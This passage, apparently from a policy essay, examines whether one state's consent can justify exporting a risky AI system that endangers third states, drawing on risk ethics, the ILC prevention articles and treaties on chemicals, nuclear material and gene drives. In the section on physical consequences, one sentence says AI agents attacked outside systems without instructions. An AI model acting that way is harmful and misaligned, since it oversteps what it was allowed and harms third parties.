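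His final rule adds a condition of fairness. People may expose someone to a risk only within a fair system for sharing risks and benefits, and only if she gains from that system. In a society with a protected upper class and a lower class that did all the dangerous work, the workers might still be slightly better off than they would be outside society, but Hansson doesn't think this would justify the risks to them. In his article on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says a fair system may have to make up for inequalities due to disease and disability. He develops the idea further in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), which has a chapter on fair exchanges.

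This account answers the ordinary-risk objection better than a threshold does. It explains why a driver needn't ask each pedestrian for consent but may not race through town for a bet. But the account has gaps. Nozick discusses a similar proposal by Charles Fried, in which people allow one another to impose normal risks of death, and points out that a child who dies in an accident has had no comparable benefit.

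It is also unclear how broadly to define the system. If it includes world trade and foreign medicine, a supplier could cite the small state's gains from them to justify almost any AI risk. One way to prevent this is to count only the benefits the small state would lose if the exporting state refused the licence. It would keep its trade and medicines, so those can't justify the risk.

The small-state case clearly fails this test, because the small state bears the whole danger, has no access to the system and gets nothing else in return. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it has a further difficulty among states, which have no common authority to keep an exchange fair. But it identifies what is wrong with the transfer more directly than the other accounts do, and it suggests a remedy short of a veto.

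### Overall expected benefit

Professional risk analysts usually take the simpler view that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits exceed the total expected harm. The best argument for this view is that it works well over many decisions. In Hansson's example, a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance largely evens out in numbers that large, so policymakers can be confident that making seat belts compulsory will save about 100 lives a year.

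The argument is weaker for rare events. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first has half the expected deaths, but nobody can know that choosing it will lead to fewer deaths this time. Governments can bundle many such decisions so that luck evens out across them. But Hansson observes that bundling could not even out a nuclear war, because there would be no long run afterwards in which to recover the loss.

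A calculation of expected benefit also leaves out who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each. Sending the repairman means about one expected death instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

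In the small-state case, the importing state expects to save 50 lives and the small state expects to lose one, so expected benefit clearly favours the licence. That would also be true if the importing state were rich, the small state were poor, and nobody offered the small state compensation. The calculation is still worth doing, because a transfer expected to do more harm than good is hard to defend. But a favourable total does not explain why the small state's people should be the ones at risk.

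### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends a form of contractualism that compares the objections of individuals, considering each person separately. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon thinks an act is right if people could justify it to others on grounds that those others could not reasonably reject. On this view, a million people's small conveniences don't add up to a reason for letting one person die.

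Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (ex ante) or what actually happens to them (ex post). Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach. He argues that a risky policy must satisfy the strongest individual claim, and that the strength of each person's claim depends on what they can expect from the policy beforehand.

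In the small-state case, the licence raises each importing-state resident's annual chance of survival by 1 in a million and lowers each small-state resident's by 1 in 2 million. The importing state's residents have the stronger claim, so the licence passes. If the same 50 lives saved were spread over a country of 200 million people, each person there would gain only 1 in 4 million, and the small state's residents would have the stronger claim. The total numbers of lives saved and lost would be the same, so this test differs from a comparison of total expected benefits.

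The verdict also depends on what people know. If the 50 patients are already in hospital and will die without the system, each has a very strong claim, even though the system saves no more people than before. Suikkanen reports the objection that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who is who.

Comparing actual outcomes avoids this but brings back the problem of paralysis. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) explains that the risks of most public policy become hard to justify if people may object based on how things turn out, but that if only prospects count, contractualism is no longer clearly different from adding up costs and benefits. If the importing state used the AI system only to pay tax refunds faster, a small-state resident who might die could reject the licence, however low the odds, because no refund is worth a life. For the same reason,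 a pedestrian could reject letting people drive to a concert.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that an ex ante view also can't explain why the eventual victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation. If the prospects were acceptable to everyone beforehand, the survivors in the small state have no complaint after the catastrophe, which is hard to believe. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante view captures our judgements in many cases but may not be a complete ethics of risk. Suikkanen proposes to count both the harms that occur and the risks people have had to live under. This seems the most reasonable version for AI supply, because it lets hospitals count for much more than tax refunds without implying that bereaved survivors agreed to the odds in theory.

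### Changing the probability

The highest acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the account used. Judged by total expected benefit, the licence is unacceptable above 1 in 20,000, because the expected deaths then exceed the 50 lives saved. Above that limit there is also no price that both governments would accept. The ex ante comparison of individuals sets a much lower limit, 1 in 500,000, because above it each small-state resident loses more than any resident of the importing state gains. The importing state has 25 times as many people as the small state, and the limits differ by the same factor.

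If the chance fell to 1 in a billion, the small state would have little basis for complaint even on Hansson's account, because he accepts that a risk that kills one person in a billion is not a high priority.

The official probability may be wrong, and Hansson thinks that for non-experts, the chance of expert error can be the largest part of a risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the safety assessment missed something and the true yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. The small state should then work with a risk of about 11 in a million instead of 1 in a million, most of it from the possible error. The expected benefit still exceeds the expected harm, by 50 lives to 11, but on the ex ante comparison the small state's residents now have the stronger claim.

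### Giving the small state a share in the benefits

Suppose the risk is again 1 in a million, but the small state's hospitals can use the system on the same terms. If it works as well there, it saves two lives a year against an expected loss of one. Every resident is better off with the arrangement, so nobody there has an ex ante objection to the licence. The benefit also counts towards compensation, but it does not change whether the risk meets a threshold, because that depends only on the size of the risk.

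It is less clear that the exchange is now fair. Residents of the importing state get twice the net gain and none of the danger, which is a mild form of Hansson's society with two classes. An extra payment, or restrictions that lowered the risk, could correct this imbalance.

The small state might prefer a full copy of the system, which would let it expose the importing state to a similar risk. The two states would then be like drivers on the same road, who each put the other at risk. Reciprocity can make a catastrophic risk fair between them without making it worth running, because both could end up in more danger than before, and other neighbours would be exposed to both copies.

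### If nobody survives

Suppose instead that the catastrophe would kill all 2 million people in the small state. A promise to compensate the victims afterwards would cost the importing state nothing, because nobody would be left to collect. Nozick offers a partial solution, in which people sell a company the right to any compensation due after their deaths and enjoy the money while they are alive. That could work for the small state if the company and the importing state would both survive. In a worldwide catastrophe neither would, so no company would pay anything for the right. The importing state would have to pay in advance, and spending the money on preventing the catastrophe would probably do the small state more good than handing it over.

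The other accounts do not easily capture how much has changed. The expected toll rises from one death a year to two, so total expected benefit still favours the licence by a wide margin. Each resident's yearly risk rises to 1 in a million, equal to what a resident of the importing state gains, so the ex ante comparison is a tie. Yet the loss of a whole people, along with its language, institutions and any later generations, seems much more than twice as bad as the loss of half of it. An analyst could add those losses to the sum, but there is no agreed way to value them. A contractualist has the further problem that most of these losses do not fall on any one person who could object.

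### What the importing state's consent adds

So far the importing government's consent has hardly affected the verdicts. If the exporting state had forced the system on the importing state, it would have wronged that state, but the small state would face the same probability of harm, still without payment or access. The same 50 lives would be weighed against one, and each resident would have the same objection. Under all five accounts, whether the risk to the small state is justified depends on those facts, and the importing state's consent changes none of them.

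The importing state's signature can still be evidence of how much it expects to benefit. A government that pays $200 million a year for an AI system presumably expects to gain at least that much, which helps an outsider estimate the benefit and the most the government would pay a neighbour exposed to the risk. The signature is weaker evidence if ministers profit personally or want the system for use against a rival. It is also little help in estimating the size of the risk abroad, which the importing state has little incentive to examine.

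The importing state's consent also matters if the catastrophe could kill its people too. Its government can settle their claims by agreeing to the risk, within the limits on what it may accept for them. The exporting state would then owe the importing state no further justification for the danger to those people, but it would still owe one to the small state.

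## What one state's consent changes in international law

In international law, as in morality, a state's consent settles only its own claims, not those of other states. The rule is in Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. If a state validly consents to another state's act, and the act stays within the limits of that consent, it does not wrong the consenting state.

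The Commission illustrates the rule with a customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany owed the other parties a duty to respect Austria's independence. Austria could agree to the union for itself, but it could not release Germany from its duty to the other parties. Similarly, a state that agrees to import an AI system gives up its own complaints against the exporting state, but its neighbours can still complain.

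A state must give its consent freely and expressly, through someone with the authority to do so. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can make it invalid. Nobody may presume that a state would have agreed if asked, so a supplier can't argue that a neighbour would have agreed because its software becomes safer. Consent covers only the act it describes. A state that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace has not thereby agreed to troop transports, and a ministry that accepts hosted access for sorting benefit claims has not agreed to let a foreign intelligence service read its files over the same connection.

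### What a supply agreement cannot sign away

The exporting and importing states can't get around Article 20 by writing a waiver into a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. (The Convention uses "third State" for any state that isn't party to the treaty, whether or not the treaty endangers it.) Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. A clause barring neighbouring states from claiming damages for an AI accident would therefore not bind them.

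This rule is about as secure as any in international law. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article in a later convention, calls it a fundamental principle and notes that the drafters argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions. Two states can also give a third state a benefit more easily than they can take one away. Under Article 36, they can create a right for it if they intend to and it assents, so a supply agreement could promise neighbouring states a prompt warning if anyone steals the model's weights.

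None of this helps a neighbour that did not already have a relevant right. It could most plausibly claim a right to have other states take care not to cause it serious harm.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Criddle and Fox-Decent's *Pollution* (2026) traces this duty to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes ruined crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter although a private company ran it.

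In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, extended the idea by holding that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain had no direct evidence that Albania laid the mines, but the Court found that Albania watched those waters so closely that it must have known about them. Because Albania gave no warning, the Court ordered it to pay compensation.

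The fullest statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which are separate from the articles on state responsibility. They place the duty on the "state of origin", the state that has the hazardous activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Article 3 requires that state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other states, or at least to minimise the risk. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The two states don't have to share a border, which is important for AI.

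Article 2(a) covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The Commission considers probability and severity together and gives no minimum figure for either. The small state in the earlier example, with a 1 in a million yearly chance of losing half its people, could therefore argue that the articles protect it, but it couldn't prove this by citing a numerical threshold. A very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous falls outside the articles.

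The standard is due diligence, which means the state of origin must behave as a good government would. If it does and harm still occurs, it has not broken the duty. More dangerous activities require more care, and the government has to keep up with technical change. The Commission expects less of poor states than of rich ones, but expects all of them to do some monitoring.

A government also can't use gaps in its own laws as an excuse. The Commission cites the arbitration over the Alabama, a British-built warship that the Confederacy used against US shipping during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. That dispute concerned wartime neutrality, but it has a parallel in AI supply. If specialists are right that US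 export regulations don't control remote access to a model, the United States could not answer a third state's complaint just by citing those regulations.

The prevention articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The underlying duty binds states as customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they accept them as legally required. The Court also treats risk assessment, notification and consultation, where appropriate, as part of due diligence. But the articles' exact deadlines and procedures don't bind a state merely because the Commission wrote them.

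### Consultation without a veto

If an exporting government accepts that the prevention articles apply to a powerful model, Article 6 prohibits anyone from supplying it without the government's authorisation and requires a new authorisation for any major change. An update that let the model complete network attacks that the previous version had failed to complete would seem to count as a major change. Article 7 then requires the government to base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. The developer may carry out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the government will have it evaluated and accept responsibility for the conclusions.

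If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the government to notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. This procedure suits a factory on a river better than a general-purpose AI model, because six months is a long time in AI development and the states likely to be affected may include nearly all states. The Commission foresaw part of this difficulty, so a government that can't identify every endangered state beforehand must notify the others once it learns which they are.

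The notice may also omit the information its readers most need. Article 14 of the United Nations' *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) lets the state of origin withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, though it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. A government could plausibly withhold both the test results and the details of the safeguards for a model that finds software flaws.

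The states then consult under Article 9 and look for a fair balance of interests. Under Article 10, they should consider, among other things, how great the risk is, how important the activity is, what prevention would cost, and whether a safer alternative exists. They should also consider the standards that the endangered state applies to its own similar activities. A government that runs the same model with weaker safeguards would therefore have less reason to complain.

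If the states can't agree, the state of origin may go ahead, though it must take the others' interests into account. The Commission denies affected states a veto because the activities are lawful and often important to the economy of the state that wants them. It draws on the Lac Lanoux award of 1957. France planned to divert water from a lake in the French Pyrenees to generate electricity and to return an equal amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain claimed that France needed its agreement. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith, but could build the scheme without its consent.

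Lac Lanoux is a weaker precedent for catastrophic risk, because Spain would get its water back and the tribunal observed that nobody had clearly claimed the works would create an abnormal danger. A state facing a chance of mass death could argue that the required care rises with the hazard, and that refusing some transfers is the only adequate precaution. The Commission's text allows that argument, but the state of origin still decides when to refuse.

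Under Article 11, a third state that has received no notice can ask for one and explain why it thinks it is at risk. If the state of origin denies the risk, the two must consult on request, and during the talks the third state can ask for safeguards or, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity. If a dispute lasts more than six months, either side can demand an impartial fact-finding commission under Article 19. The states must consider its report in good faith but don't have to follow it. Criddle and Fox-Decent go further and argue that due diligence itself obliges states to negotiate or seek outside dispute settlement when they disagree about the harm.

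A third state may have a complaint before any harm occurs. Pemmaraju, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recounts that under an early outline, states had no right of action merely because another state had skipped the required steps. A later rapporteur dropped that rule but would have allowed redress only if harm followed. Under the final commentary, failing in the duty of prevention could engage a state's responsibility, with no requirement of actual damage. A government that was not warned about a dangerous transfer could therefore object to the lack of warning without proving that the risk alone had wronged its people.

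### Whether software has "physical consequences"

Article 1 limits the prevention articles to activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. According to the Commission's commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality.

Software fits this description awkwardly. Running a model takes chips and electricity, but so does running a central bank's payment system, so using physical equipment can't be enough to meet it. The final harm may be clearly physical, as when an attack stops a hospital's ventilators. If the attack only erases patients' records, the hospital can argue that it has lost property, which the articles protect, but the harm has a much weaker connection to anything physical about the AI system.

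In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles can cover the danger of an accidental explosion because it comes from the properties of the stored material. But storing weapons doesn't entail that anyone will fire them in a war. Similarly, supplying an AI system doesn't entail that a user will attack a hospital with it, so deliberate misuse probably falls outside the articles. An agent that attacks outsiders without instructions, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is more like an accidental explosion, because the danger comes from the system itself. For the articles to cover such an attack, a court would still have to accept that a tendency in software counts as a physical quality.

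An engineered pandemic raises a different difficulty. Making a virus in a laboratory clearly has physical consequences, and the laboratory's government would have to prevent an escape. But the articles would then cover the laboratory's work, and supplying the AI system that helped the scientists would be one step removed from that work.

The Commission limited the articles partly to keep its task manageable, so customary law may be wider. The Corfu Channel principle concerns acts contrary to other states' rights and has no express requirement of physical consequences. It is probably the best argument for a state whose hospitals lose their records, but it applies only if a government knows of the acts, and a government seldom knows what each user of a model is doing. The Court's more general statements of the prevention duty concern the environment, so they would apply more naturally to a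 released pathogen than to a hacked database.

### Which state is the state of origin

The Commission treats territory as the main test of jurisdiction. A state also has duties for some activities outside its territory, such as those on ships that fly its flag. When several states have jurisdiction over one activity, each must comply with the articles, jointly where appropriate. If their claims compete, the claim based on territory prevails.

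#### Hosted access

Suppose a user in the importing state sends instructions to a model on servers in the exporting state, and the model breaks into a hospital network in a third state. The exporting state is a strong candidate for state of origin because the computing takes place there. But the user gives the instructions in the importing state, whose police can arrest him. The most sensible reading is that each state has duties that match what it can control. The exporting state should make the developer test the model, watch for misuse and close dangerous accounts. The importing state should regulate and prosecute its users.

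The servers may be in yet another country. If territory alone determined responsibility, the main duty would fall on that country, which might supply little more than land and electricity. The developer's home government would escape that duty, even though it can order changes to the model. The rule on concurrent jurisdiction is better because it keeps both governments responsible. The Commission also accepts that territory does not always determine who is responsible. For example, when a foreign ship passes through coastal waters, its flag state must prevent harm from the ship.

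#### Transferred weights

Once the importing state runs a copy of the model on its own machines, it is the state of origin for what the model does there. By consenting to the import, it has allowed a hazardous activity on its territory, so it has duties towards its neighbours. It must assess the danger, warn the states at risk and, if necessary, shut the system down.

The importing state may know too little to do this well. Pemmaraju describes a similar problem that the Commission faced after the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the US company Union Carbide. Developing countries objected that a host state might not really control such a plant or be able to learn its risks. A 1989 draft would have bound a state only if it knew, or could have known, about the activity. A later version presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, which didn't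 satisfy those countries either.

The test in the final commentary is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. An importing government might have a defence if it tested a model competently and missed a well-hidden danger, but probably not if it relied on the seller's marketing, because due diligence includes reasonable efforts to find out the facts.

The exporting state is harder to hold responsible once it has transferred the weights. A third state would have to argue that the transfer itself was the hazardous activity, and the weapons stockpile example counts against this argument where the harm depends on a later user's choice. The argument is stronger if the model was likely to cause harm however carefully its new owner ran it. Since the exporting state can't recall the weights, due diligence would have to focus on its checks before release. If a court rejected the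 argument, the exporting state would have no duty to prevent harm from the model's use abroad, even though it knew the most about the model and the state with that duty might know the least.

### Helping another state to do wrong

The exporting state may also be responsible if the importing government itself uses the system against others. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. The article mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the helping state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act, which makes responsibility much harder to prove.

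An exporting government that gave a hacking model to a foreign intelligence service to help it disable another country's hospitals would be responsible under either version. It would not be responsible if it supplied the model for defence and the recipient secretly used it for attacks. What the government learns after the export matters more with hosted access, because a government that learned of the attacks and kept the service running would be giving further help with full knowledge. With transferred weights, the help is largely complete at the handover, so what the government knew then matters most.

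A recipient state's willingness to accept aid does not give the supplier a defence against a third state's complaint. In 1984 Iran protested that Britain was giving Iraq financial and military aid, allegedly including chemical weapons used against Iranian troops. Britain denied having or supplying such weapons. Iraq's willingness to receive aid would not have answered Iran's complaint, which was about Iran's own rights.

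Article 16 has wide gaps. It covers help to states, so it doesn't apply if criminals in the importing state misuse the system. The help must also come from a state, and a company's sale is not automatically its government's act. If an attack would clearly have happened without the help, the assisting state doesn't have to compensate for the attack itself. An exporting state could rely on this rule if other suppliers offered equally capable models.

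The third state may also have trouble getting a court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice won't decide a case if it would first have to rule on whether an absent state had acted lawfully. A claim that the exporting state assisted the importing state's attack will often require such a ruling, so the importing state could obstruct the case by refusing to take part. The exporting state would still be legally responsible, and the third state could still protest through diplomatic channels.

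### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change that makes the prevention duty easier to apply to worldwide risks. The Court held that the duty protects the climate system, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct harm across a border, like the fumes from Trail, and not a global process with many causes. The duty still requires due diligence rather than guaranteed success, but the Court called the standard of diligence stringent where the climate is concerned.

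The opinion also addresses excuses that an exporting government might offer for AI. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from the UN's information centre, stresses that the duties bind even states that haven't joined the main climate treaties, and that a lack of absolute scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) concludes that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. Private companies develop most of the leading AI models, so a government could not answer a complaint merely by saying it had sold nothing itself.

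According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate *erga omnes*, meaning to the international community as a whole. If catastrophic AI risk fell under a similar duty, the importing state would be one of about 200 states with a claim, and its consent could not release the exporting state from its duty to the others. A third state could also object without proving that it was the most likely victim.

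The Court's opinion is good authority for extending the prevention duty from local harm to global harm, but much weaker authority for extending it to AI. The Court was interpreting duties to protect the environment, and an advisory opinion doesn't bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case. The Court also justified the strict standard partly by finding the risk to the climate "indisputably established", relying on the UN's scientific panel. Experts still dispute whether there is a real risk of an AI-enabled pandemic or of loss of control.

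### The case for a duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI development because AI might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about the risk. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm, and on the right to life, which it says obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. The paper regards the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law but acknowledges that its exact legal scope is disputed.

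The argument from precaution is stronger when it treats precaution as part of due diligence. The Court's climate opinion includes precautionary measures, where necessary, among the elements of due diligence, so a third state could ask for them without proving that precaution is a separate rule binding on all states. The right to life is harder to use for people abroad because a state owes its human rights duties mainly to people under its jurisdiction, and voters and patients in a distant country usually fall outside it. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right on both points, a duty to regulate would not require an exporting government to refuse a transfer. It could create a serious licensing system, examine the transfer carefully and still approve it.

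The main decisions behind the prevention duty concern fumes, mines, rivers and greenhouse gases, not AI, although a national court may have applied the duty to AI. The lack of a ruling on AI would not show that the duty is absent. Albania had a duty to warn ships about the mines before the International Court of Justice ruled on it, and the Court applied the prevention duty to the climate over the objections of states that thought the duty too narrow to cover it.

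The lack of a clear precedent still weakens a third state's position. An exporting government could dispute whether its country is the state of origin, whether software has physical consequences, and whether the probability of disaster is high enough to count. The International Court of Justice could decide those questions only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly could avoid that obstacle by asking the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did for climate change.

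## Who could decide in place of the importing state alone

Governments already have treaties on some hazards that spread far beyond the importing state. A pesticide sprayed in the tropics can end up in the fat of Arctic seals, refrigerant gases thin the ozone layer over every country, and a reactor bought for electricity can also make material for a bomb. These treaties give the importing state's consent a much smaller role than Basel, Rotterdam and Cartagena do.

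### Five regimes for hazards that spread

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and travel long distances through air and water. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A and restrict those in Annex B, which include the insecticide DDT. Under Article 3(2), a party may import a listed chemical only to dispose of it safely or for a use that the treaty still permits that party, even if its government would consent to importing it for another purpose.

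Under the Stockholm Convention, an expert committee examines each chemical proposed for listing. Article 8(7) requires it to ask whether the chemical is likely to travel far enough and do enough harm to warrant global action, and scientific uncertainty is not a reason to stop the process. If the parties can't reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can list a chemical, though a party that objects can opt out. In 2015, the parties voted to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's objection. The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to list a chemical, and a few objectors have kept chrysotile asbestos off its list for about twenty years.

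The 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury keeps importer consent but limits what a state can consent to. Under Article 3(6), an exporting state needs the importing state's written consent and may send mercury only for a use the treaty allows or for safe interim storage. The treaty also bans new mercury mines and phases out many products and industrial processes that use mercury. Its main gap is small-scale gold mining, the largest human source of mercury in the air. Article 7 requires states to reduce mercury use in this mining and to end it only where feasible, so a government can still consent to imports of mercury that will drift over its neighbours.

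The Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets a timetable for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It limits each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so every import counts against a limit the state negotiated with the other parties. Article 4 bars trade in the chemicals with states outside the treaty. This gave states a strong reason to join, and every UN member has done so. Developing countries got an extra ten years to meet the original limits, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps them comply.

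Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. After six months, the change binds every party, including those that voted against it.

In the nuclear trade, the importing state has to accept inspection. Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies these safeguards by checking records, installing seals and cameras, and sending inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974.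 Since 1992 its members have generally required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities before they sell it a reactor or fuel. In 2008, after heavy US lobbying, the group exempted India from this requirement, although India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 gives the decision to the exporting state. Article 6 forbids a transfer if that state knows the weapons would be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes. In other cases, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the weapons could undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It must refuse the export if it finds an "overriding" risk. The exporting state judges its own sale, and no outside body can reverse the decision. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it, and Russia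 never signed.

| Regime | Main control | What the importer's consent does | Say for third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Bans and restrictions on listed chemicals | Cannot open up a banned use | Vote on listing |
| Minamata | Limits on mercury mining, products and uses | Necessary for export, but only for allowed uses | Vote on the limits |
| Montreal | Phase-out of production and consumption | Cannot raise the importer's limit | Vote on timetables |
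| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Safeguards as a condition of supply | Commits the importer to inspection | Indirect, through the IAEA |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Exporting state's risk assessment | Does not replace the assessment | None before the transfer |

The Montreal Protocol protects third states best, but the chemicals it phases out had substitutes, and nobody benefited from their escape into the air. A phase-out of capable AI systems would also end the software repairs and medical uses that benefit third states. The nuclear regime is a closer model because governments want reactors for good reasons. But it relies on counting material. Inspectors try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, and this method would not detect the copying of a model's weights because the original stays in place.

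### Gene drives

A gene drive is an engineered genetic element that spreads a trait through a wild population. An ordinary gene has a 50 per cent chance of passing to each offspring, while a drive has a higher chance, ideally 100 per cent. In that ideal case, if mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share of gene copies without the drive squares with each generation. Starting from 99 per cent, it falls after eight generations to 0.99^256, or about 8 per cent. The drive's share therefore rises from 1 to about 92 per cent, which in mosquitoes could take less than a year. Real drives would spread more slowly, since some carriers would be less fit and some targets would become resistant.

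If a government approves such a release to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, the insects will cross the border, and the neighbouring state will get the drive too, along with less malaria and whatever ecological damage follows. If the first country developed the drive itself, there was no import in the ordinary sense and no importing state to ask. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the technology, argues that cross-border movement is almost inevitable and that this undermines Cartagena's advance informed agreement. The argument is persuasive for drives designed to spread without limit. Scientists are also working on drives that would die out or stay in one area, and for those an ordinary consent procedure might be enough.

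*Synthetic biology*, a 2018 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena's parent treaty, calls on governments to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit the harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The decision does not require a neighbouring government's consent. Affected communities may therefore have a stronger claim to be asked than neighbouring states, although national law can qualify the communities' claim.

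Six years later, the parties to the Cartagena Protocol received detailed advice on assessing these risks. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024) warns that it may be impossible to halt a gene drive's spread or reverse its effects. It lists cross-border movement and liability among the "related issues" that fall outside the risk assessment itself. In a decision published by the Convention, the parties invite governments to use the guidance and call on them to consider those issues, but the guidance remains voluntary. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) calls the result a turning point. The network exists to support such research, so its approval mainly suggests that researchers didn't expect the guidance to stop their work.

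*CBD* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026), an account written for Third World Network, describes a deadlock in the next round of talks, held in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new expert group to assess synthetic biology, while Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Russia raised the problem of cross-border movement, but most of the argument was about the expert group and who would assess what. The draft published by the Convention on Biological Diversity left open whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take precautions. But in October the parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing modified organisms, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

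This process has been slow. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) dates the parties' first expert group on synthetic biology to 2014, ten years before the guidance. The delay did little harm, because by February 2024 nobody had released an engineered drive even in a small field trial. Governments that want rules for AI supply don't have that much time, since suppliers already serve customers around the world. It is also harder to decide which states to ask about an AI system that can attack any connected network, because its effects aren't limited to one region. With gene drives, biologists can map where a mosquito species lives, and the states in that area could negotiate a regional agreement.

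### Consent by every state

The most literal way to respect third states' claims would be to require all of them to agree. The UN has 193 members. If each has an independent 99 per cent probability of agreeing to a transfer, the probability that all agree is 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent. For an even chance, each state would have to be about 99.64 per cent likely to agree. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance of unanimity is 82 per cent, and a supplier that proposed four such transfers would more likely than not have at least one blocked.

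Real governments don't decide independently, so the chance of unanimity could be well above 14 per cent. But bargaining lowers it, because a government that knows its signature is required can ask for money, or for a concession on fishing rights, before it signs.

Negotiators could make approvals easier by counting a state's silence as agreement. But a small foreign ministry might stay silent because it has nobody who can read a cybersecurity evaluation, and prior informed consent exists partly to protect states in that position.

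Universal consent represents every government equally, which no other design fully does, but it has serious drawbacks. For a model that finds flaws in software, sending full test results to 193 governments would create a new danger. A decision would also take too long, since the Cartagena Protocol allows a single importing state 270 days to decide on a modified plant. And a leading AI power is very unlikely to give its rivals a veto over its sales. If a transfer is so dangerous that only everyone's agreement could justify it, governments would do better to ban it.

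### Consultation of affected states

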